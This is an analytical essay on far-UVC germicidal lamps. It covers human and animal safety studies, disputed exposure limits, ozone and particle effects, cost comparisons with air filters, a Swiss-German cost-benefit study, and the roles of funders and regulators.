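- Kousha and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm Far-UVC from filtered Krypton-Chloride excimer lamps*, put 38 people in a simulated office and found no significant eye discomfort. They measured the dose at the top of the head, and the most exposed quarter received 20 to 50 mJ/cm² there. If the mannequin's 5.8% applies, their eyes received no more than about 3.
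- In *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222-nm far-ultraviolet-C lamp irradiation* (2025), Sugihara's group exposed five people to as much as 75 mJ/cm², with a filter over one eye for comparison. They found no clinically significant inflammation of the cornea and no lasting damage over six months. But participants reported watering, dryness, redness and mild pain, which began about two hours after the exposure started and went away within 11 hours.

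The last result suggests that ACGIH's eye limit of 161 mJ/cm², more than twice the highest dose in that experiment, is too high to guarantee comfort. Ceiling lamps at the skin limit would usually give the eyes only about 28 mJ/cm², however, so most office workers should be fine. In a 2025 study of long-term harm, 48 mice on the same 66-week schedule as in the skin experiment showed no significant loss of visual sharpness or contrast sensitivity.

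### The 2024 review and the dispute over limits

*Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (Görlitz, Justen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that current evidence supports using far-UVC within existing guidelines. It also says that researchers need to find the upper safety limit, particularly for the acute phase of a pandemic, when people may need more protection. Esvelt was one of the paper's two corresponding authors, along with David Sliney, a specialist in ultraviolet hazards. The 30 authors also included Brenner, Eadie, Kaidzu and Yamano.

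Görlitz and colleagues propose a three-part research agenda, starting with studies of possible mechanisms of harm, since a search for one familiar kind of DNA damage could miss others. In *222-Nanometer Far-UVC Exposure Results in DNA Damage and Transcriptional Changes* (2022), for example, Ong and colleagues shone the light on unprotected skin and eye cells. They found signs of DNA damage and changes in gene activity, although the usual lesions were absent and the cells kept growing. Intact skin would have shielded those cells, so the result shows that safety depends heavily on this barrier.

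The second part is to measure action spectra, which show how strongly each wavelength causes a given effect. Exposure limits are based on these curves, and better curves would show whether an LED at 230 nanometres needs a stricter limit than a lamp at 222. The third part is to run long trials at the high doses Esvelt hopes to use. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes a later plan by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, which also starts with the doses needed and the light's biological and chemical effects.

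The "existing guidelines" in that conclusion set different limits. ACGIH's are 7 times ICNIRP's for eyes and 21 times for skin. ACGIH raised its limits after Sliney and a colleague argued in 2021 that the old ones rested on a flawed experiment from the 1970s. The light source in that experiment emitted a broad band of wavelengths, so harm from longer wavelengths could have made the shorter ones look more dangerous than they are.

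Udovicic and colleagues find this criticism plausible but consider the newer evidence weak too. It includes Eadie's test on one man and several studies with few participants. They also question whether some teams, including Kaidzu's and Yamano's, measured their doses correctly, because a common meter comes calibrated for 172 nanometres and gives wrong readings at 222 without a correction. A more carefully measured 2025 study of reddening in mouse skin also supports limits above ICNIRP's, though it didn't look at DNA damage.

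Esvelt proposes an open call for the public's concerns and preregistered experiments that several laboratories would repeat, to find out how far the limits could rise if every building had lamps. He reported in 2022 that ICNIRP had declined to change its limits until there were multiple new safety studies. SSK, the German commission, considers the data insufficient to rule out health risks and wants legally binding protection for the public at least as strict as the ICNIRP-based rules for workers. Udovicic and her co-authors helped to prepare SSK's opinion, so it isn't fully separate from theirs.

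The critics' best argument is that far-UVC lamps in public places would expose people whose doses nobody monitors, and that doses from different places add up. Employers can monitor a worker's dose and make allowances for a medical condition, but nobody can do that for shoppers or schoolchildren, some of whom take drugs that make skin sensitive to light. Someone who receives the full permitted dose over eight hours at work, then spends two more hours under similar lamps on the train and in a shop, exceeds the limit by 25%. This would happen more often if Esvelt's plan were widely adopted.

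Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues share Esvelt's concern about engineered viruses and think the evidence for far-UVC is strong (*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, 2025). But until researchers settle the long-term questions, they recommend upper-room UV and air cleaners for places where people regularly spend more than a small part of the day. They reason that a defence that runs all the time, before any outbreak, needs to carry less health risk than one used only in an emergency.

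The SecureBio employee suggested lamps with a normal mode and a much brighter emergency mode, perhaps with compulsory goggles. This makes sense for a known pandemic, when some risk to the eyes would be worth taking, but it wouldn't help against a stealth pandemic, because nobody would know when to switch modes.

### Lamps that brighten when people talk

Esvelt's own proposal for using brighter light is a speech-activated lamp, which would deliver 1 mJ/cm² per second while people talk. The table compares the doses with ACGIH's limits, assuming that eyes receive 5.8% of the skin dose.

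| When the bright light is on | Skin dose per day (mJ/cm²) | Multiple of skin limit | Eye dose per day (mJ/cm²) | Multiple of eye limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| While the person speaks (6,400 seconds) | 6,400 | 13 | 371 | 2.3 |
| While either of two people speaks (12,800 seconds) | 12,800 | 27 | 742 | 4.6 |
| All of an eight-hour day | 28,800 | 60 | 1,670 | 10 |

The second row is more realistic than the first because it includes the time spent listening. Even if only a third of this talk took place under the lamps, the skin dose would be about nine times ACGIH's limit and 185 times ICNIRP's. In larger meetings each person listens for longer, so the dose would be higher.

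Esvelt claims that such lamps could stay within future limits, so exceeding today's limits doesn't refute him. But he needs limits many times higher than ACGIH's, and the long-term mouse studies tested no more than 400 mJ/cm² a day. The only support for skin doses of this size comes from brief exposures on very few people. A daily eye dose of 371 mJ/cm² is about five times the highest dose in the experiment that caused mild pain. Speech-activated lamps therefore look unlikely to be acceptable for everyday use at this intensity unless people wear eye protection.

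### Ozone and fine particles

Light at 222 nanometres has enough energy to split an oxygen molecule into two atoms. Each atom can join another oxygen molecule to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Indoors, ozone reacts with vapours from cleaning products, furniture and people's skin. Some of the resulting compounds evaporate less easily than the original vapours, so they condense into fine particles.

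At the brightness of current lamps, the effect on indoor air seems to be small. Narouei and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Germicidal Far-UVC on Ozone and Particulate Matter*, measured it in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. One lamp, the number the manufacturer recommended, made no significant difference to ozone or fine particles. Four lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion and the number of particles by 16%, give or take 10 percentage points. *An excimer lamp to provide far-ultraviolet C irradiation for dining-table disinfection* puts the average ozone from lamps in a mechanically ventilated dining hall at 1.2 parts per billion.

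In slides that the US Food and Drug Administration posted in December 2025, Brenner concluded that changes in air quality are significant only when lamps exceed current limits in very airtight rooms. Esvelt's brighter lamps would exceed those limits. His speech-activated setting is 60 times the average intensity at ACGIH's skin limit, and ozone forms in proportion to the light, so lamps that added 1 part per billion of ozone at the skin limit could add up to 60 during a long conversation. The US ozone standard for outdoor air is 70 parts per billion.

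Esvelt responds to the ozone concern by pointing out that opening a window also raises indoor ozone. He is right, because outdoor air usually contains more ozone than indoor air, and an open window could easily add more than Narouei's four lamps did. But a window also lets vapours and particles out, whereas a lamp adds ozone while they remain in the room, so his comparison is fair for ozone but understates the particle problem with lamps.

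To limit ozone from the lamps, Esvelt proposes ventilation, catalysts that break ozone down, and sensors that turn the lamps off in empty rooms. Ventilation works, but the lamps are most useful in poorly ventilated rooms, where they also pollute most. A 2023 modelling study found that far-UVC affects indoor air less than conventional germicidal UV does in well-ventilated rooms, but more in poorly ventilated ones, such as those in many schools. Sensors would stop ozone from building up before people arrive, but wouldn't reduce the amount the lamps produce while people are there.

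A catalyst can treat only the air that reaches it, so it would probably need a fan, and a fan with a filter would remove germs on its own. Removing ozone may not be enough, either. In a 2025 experiment, Goss and Kroll found that far-UVC formed new particles through chemistry substantially different from that caused by ozone alone. They recommended keeping the light at the lowest level that still works, but Esvelt needs a high level to protect people during conversation.

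## Paying for the lamps and getting them installed

Esvelt asks funders to pay for research on far-UVC and expects employers to pay for the lamps. Under his 2022 plan, funders would first sponsor preregistered, repeated safety experiments free of conflicts of interest. ICNIRP and ACGIH would use the results to review their exposure limits. Meanwhile, the workplace trials would measure how many infections the lamps prevent and how much money they save. He thinks that if the results are good and the public approves, employers will buy lamps to avoid paying for sick days.

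### Why ordinary illness has to pay

Esvelt puts US losses from common infectious diseases at about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. He is relying on employers to buy the lamps to avoid these losses, not out of fear of pandemics. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected the first buyers to include cruise lines and technology companies with very highly paid staff, and coffee shops to follow once the lamps became prestigious.

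He also pointed out that fire costs the United States about $300 billion a year, most of it for prevention. This suggests that a rich country can afford such protection, but not that the market will provide it. Building codes require owners to install alarms and sprinklers, but no such rule requires anyone to buy far-UVC lamps.

Employers also bear only part of the cost of illness. *Solid-State Far-UVC Emission* (Götting and Belenky, 2024), a workshop report for the nonprofit Convergent Research, puts the US cost of respiratory infections before COVID-19 at around $200 billion in economic losses and over $1 trillion in harm to health. An employer who counts only lost work would ignore more than four-fifths of that total and would probably buy too few lamps.

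The lamps that employers buy to prevent colds may also be too dim for the pandemics that worry Esvelt. In Götting and Belenky's model of a classroom, 1 microwatt per square centimetre keeps the risk of catching COVID-19 below 1% in an ordinary case, but the same protection against measles takes at least 5. If the infected person is a superspreader, even 16, about ACGIH's skin limit, isn't enough for either disease. Employers have no commercial reason to pay for the extra brightness, so a government that wants it would probably have to pay the added cost.

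Under Esvelt's timetable, the lamps would be in wide use in high- and middle-income countries one or two decades after 2023, between 2033 and 2043. He expected tens of thousands of people to be able to start a pandemic before then, by about 2032.

### What the lamps cost now

In 2022 Esvelt put the cost of KrCl lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and suggested that they might already prevent enough illness to justify widespread installation. This suggestion looks too optimistic. If each worker has 10 square metres, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year, so they would have to prevent at least half of the $2,000 loss from illness to break even.

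Lamps are much cheaper now. Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, compares a $2,500 lamp with a newer $500 model, the Aerolamp. (Jeff Kaufman works at SecureBio but wrote this in a personal capacity.) He assumes an Aerolamp's output falls to 70% of its initial level after 11,000 hours, about five years of office use.

The table applies these prices to an office with one lamp per 30 square metres, the size of room Kaufman used, and assumes that both lamps last five years. The two newer estimates include electricity but not installation.

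| Lamps | Cost per 100 m² a year | Cost per worker a year | Share of the $2,000 loss they must prevent to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Esvelt's 2022 estimate | $10,000 to $20,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 | 50 to 100% |
| $2,500 lamp | $1,700 | $170 | 8% |
| $500 lamp | $340 | $34 | 2% |

Esvelt may have assumed more light per square metre, so the comparison with his estimate is rough. Still, price no longer looks like the main obstacle in offices. Employers still lack evidence from infection trials that the lamps prevent even 2 to 8% of illness. Hospitals face higher costs, because a lamp that runs day and night reaches 11,000 hours of use in 15 months.

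Longview Philanthropy, which funds far-UVC research, says the lamps are too expensive for a significant fraction of indoor spaces. Esvelt hopes that countries with a lot of tuberculosis will eventually build germicidal light into every bulb, but a reader of Kaufman's article pointed out that in Nigeria even an Aerolamp costs about nine times the monthly minimum wage.

Kaufman was replying to Damon Binder, who had argued that air filters do the same job for less money. Kaufman estimated that the Aerolamp and the cheapest filter both cost $53 over five years for each equivalent air change per hour in a 30-square-metre room. But the filter is so noisy at full speed that people unplug it, and running it at half speed doubles that cost to $106.

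Lamps compare better with filters in large rooms, where the light travels further through the air before it hits a wall. In a room eight times as large, Kaufman puts the cost of the lamp at $230 and that of the half-speed filter at $848. He appears to leave out the lamp's declining output, which would raise its cost to about $270, still far less than the filter's. Binder has since added the Aerolamp to his analysis and agreed that lamps scale better.

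Filters have an advantage against an unknown germ, though, because they trap particles whatever germ the particles carry. Kaufman's figures use the median result for 25 bacteria and viruses, and the lamp works about 100 times faster on the most sensitive of these than on the most resistant. Against the most resistant one, the lamp would cost about $1,400 per air change in the small room, far more than the filter.

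### Cheaper light from LEDs

KrCl lamps turn about 1% or less of their electricity into far-UVC. This hardly affects the running cost, since an Aerolamp uses about $16.50 of electricity in five years. The price of the hardware is a bigger problem. Götting and Belenky thought that fixtures, which then cost $500 to $2,000, might become up to ten times cheaper but were unlikely to fall much below $100.

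LEDs could eventually be cheaper, but an inefficient LED emits so little light that a fixture needs many of them. An unsigned briefing from around 2022, *Germicidal ultraviolet light is highly effective for airborne pathogen biodefense*, put the efficiency of far-UVC LEDs below 1%, compared with 60% for blue LEDs. This helps explain why Esvelt wants at least a 50-fold gain. Participants in Götting and Belenky's workshop saw promise in better aluminium gallium nitride LEDs and in devices that double the frequency of blue laser light, which would change its wavelength from 444 to 222 nanometres.

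Götting and Belenky advise funders that safety studies, infection trials and clear standards may matter more than direct spending on these devices. Without evidence, few institutions will recommend far-UVC, so few people will buy lamps and investors will have little reason to develop cheaper ones.

### A cost-benefit study from Switzerland and Germany

In *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) modelled lamps in restaurants, offices and waiting rooms. They used software from the physics laboratory CERN to estimate how many infections the lamps would prevent, given each room's size, occupancy and ventilation. They put a value on the healthcare savings, the economic gains and the extra years of healthy life, and counted the costs of buying, installing, maintaining and running the lamps.

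The table gives the benefit for each franc or euro spent. The last column comes from the study's preprint, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Far-UVC Lamps for Reducing Indoor Infection Transmission*.

| Scenario | Switzerland | Germany | Germany, preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal winter (22 weeks) | 30 to 290 | 10 to 110 | 7 to 226 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 (4-week wave) | 65 to 430 | 30 to 190 | 118 to 449 |
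| Severe pandemic (8-week wave) | 2,300 to 20,500 | 1,000 to 9,000 | 659 to 18,946 |

Even at the lowest published ratio, 10 for a German winter, the lamps would pay for themselves if they prevented only a tenth as many infections as the model predicts. But the German figures changed a lot between versions, so they must be sensitive to the assumptions. The conclusion changed too. The preprint called the lamps safe and effective, while the published paper says they "seem" so but "need real-world validation".

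The study also doesn't show that lamps would be profitable for the people who buy them. A restaurant owner pays for the lamp, while most of the benefit goes to customers, their employers and their health insurers. And a customer who avoids a cold at dinner may catch it at home the next day. The Nova Scotia care-home trial may provide better data on costs. Nix and colleagues plan to compare spending on the lamps with spending on testing and treatment, including treatment for any eye or skin injuries.

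The figures support Esvelt's decision to promote the lamps as protection against ordinary illness. The severe-pandemic ratios apply only if such a pandemic happens. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected benefit in Switzerland is about 23 to 205 francs per franc spent, slightly less than the benefit in a normal winter.

### From SecureBio to Blueprint Biosecurity

SecureBio led the development of a coordinated safety review and research plan in 2022. This work produced the 2024 safety review. Its first author, Görlitz, worked at SecureBio and also published his own assessment of the field after eight months. He and his colleagues proposed an infection trial on offshore oil platforms, whose crews are isolated like the ships' crews Esvelt had suggested. SecureBio's statement that it isn't currently pursuing work on physical defences is undated, but the same page lists publications from 2024,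 so it was probably written that year or later.

Blueprint Biosecurity now does most of the coordinating. It released its research plan, the far-UVC Blueprint, in March 2025 and asked the public for comments, much as Esvelt had recommended. The plan ends with trials that randomise whole groups of people. A Blueprint Biosecurity staff member explained in Works in Progress that no company wants to pay for such trials, because its competitors would benefit from the results for free. This is a gap in Esvelt's market argument, since employers won't buy lamps without evidence.

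Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that wide adoption was "not a near-term thing". The Blueprint, however, presents far-UVC as a near-term tool and makes ten recommendations for deploying it, according to Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025).

Blueprint also funds experiments, and in October 2025 it announced about $1 million for two teams to test far-UVC on aerosols produced by people. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) reports that one team will study influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19. The experiments would fill an important gap, because droplets from people contain proteins from saliva and mucus that may shield a virus from the light.

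Longview Philanthropy gave Blueprint a grant for research that is likely to focus on eye safety and air quality. In its first call for proposals, Blueprint asked at what dose people's eyes become irritated and how quickly they recover. FindATrial's *Safe far-UVC light to reduce airborne infections* also lists a public grant, from the US National Institutes of Health to Columbia University, for research on the health hazards of far-UVC.

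### Regulation

An American office can install far-UVC lamps without a regulator's approval. The Food and Drug Administration gets involved if a company markets a lamp as a medical device, and the Environmental Protection Agency has some authority because it regulates devices that kill germs. But as of 2023 no agency had clear overall responsibility. Lamps are therefore easy to sell, but buyers have no official judgement that they are safe and effective. Private certification could help, and Kaufman reports that Aerolamp's makers are working on a cheaper version that they intend to certify.

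Building standards may increase demand for the lamps more than product approval would. In 2023 ASHRAE, the engineering society behind many US ventilation rules, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols. It specifies how much clean air a room needs but lets the owner choose the technology. Far-UVC lamps could meet it cheaply once engineers agree on how to measure the clean air that a lamp provides. If governments wrote the standard into law, the lamps would have legal backing closer to that of fire safety.

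European authorities are more cautious. Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK) wants binding limits for public places. In June 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health advised households not to use or import open UV-C devices, including far-UVC lamps (*Fact sheet UV-C disinfection devices for domestic use*, 2026). The Swiss advice doesn't affect the offices and restaurants in the cost-benefit study, but it works against Esvelt's goal of stopping a very contagious germ, which would also spread at home.

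### Whether funders should favour far-UVC

In late 2023 a charity that advises donors argued that the evidence for far-UVC did not yet justify the enthusiasm for it. The charity thought conventional UV might be better value in many settings, since upper-room lamps already work fairly well and the comparison depends on the room's shape and how its air mixes. It therefore advised funders not to favour one wavelength, and to press governments to fund large studies of how well different systems reduce infection.

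Götting and Belenky cite a cost of about $14 per equivalent air change for upper-room UV, compared with $135 for ventilation. These figures are hard to interpret without a room size, but the roughly tenfold difference suggests that upper-room UV is much cheaper than ventilation where ceilings are high enough, at least for cleaning the air that the whole room shares.

Donors have more reason to favour far-UVC when they fund research than when they fund installation. The market for far-UVC is too small to pay for its safety studies, so they may not happen without donors, whereas conventional UV has already been used for decades. A donor paying to protect a particular building should choose whatever works best there.

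The charity also warned that a rushed rollout could turn the public against all germicidal light. Suppose that hurrying brings protection forward by one year, but a backlash would delay it by 20. If the risk of a pandemic is the same every year, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a backlash by less than about 5 percentage points. If the risk grows over time, as Esvelt expects, the later years of protection matter more and the case for patience is stronger.

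Esvelt mostly agrees about the need for caution. He wants to consult the public because someone may raise a problem the experts have missed. He bases this view on his laboratory's work with communities on proposals to engineer wild animals. His 2022 recommendations also include better ventilation and other germicidal lights, so he isn't asking funders to back far-UVC alone.
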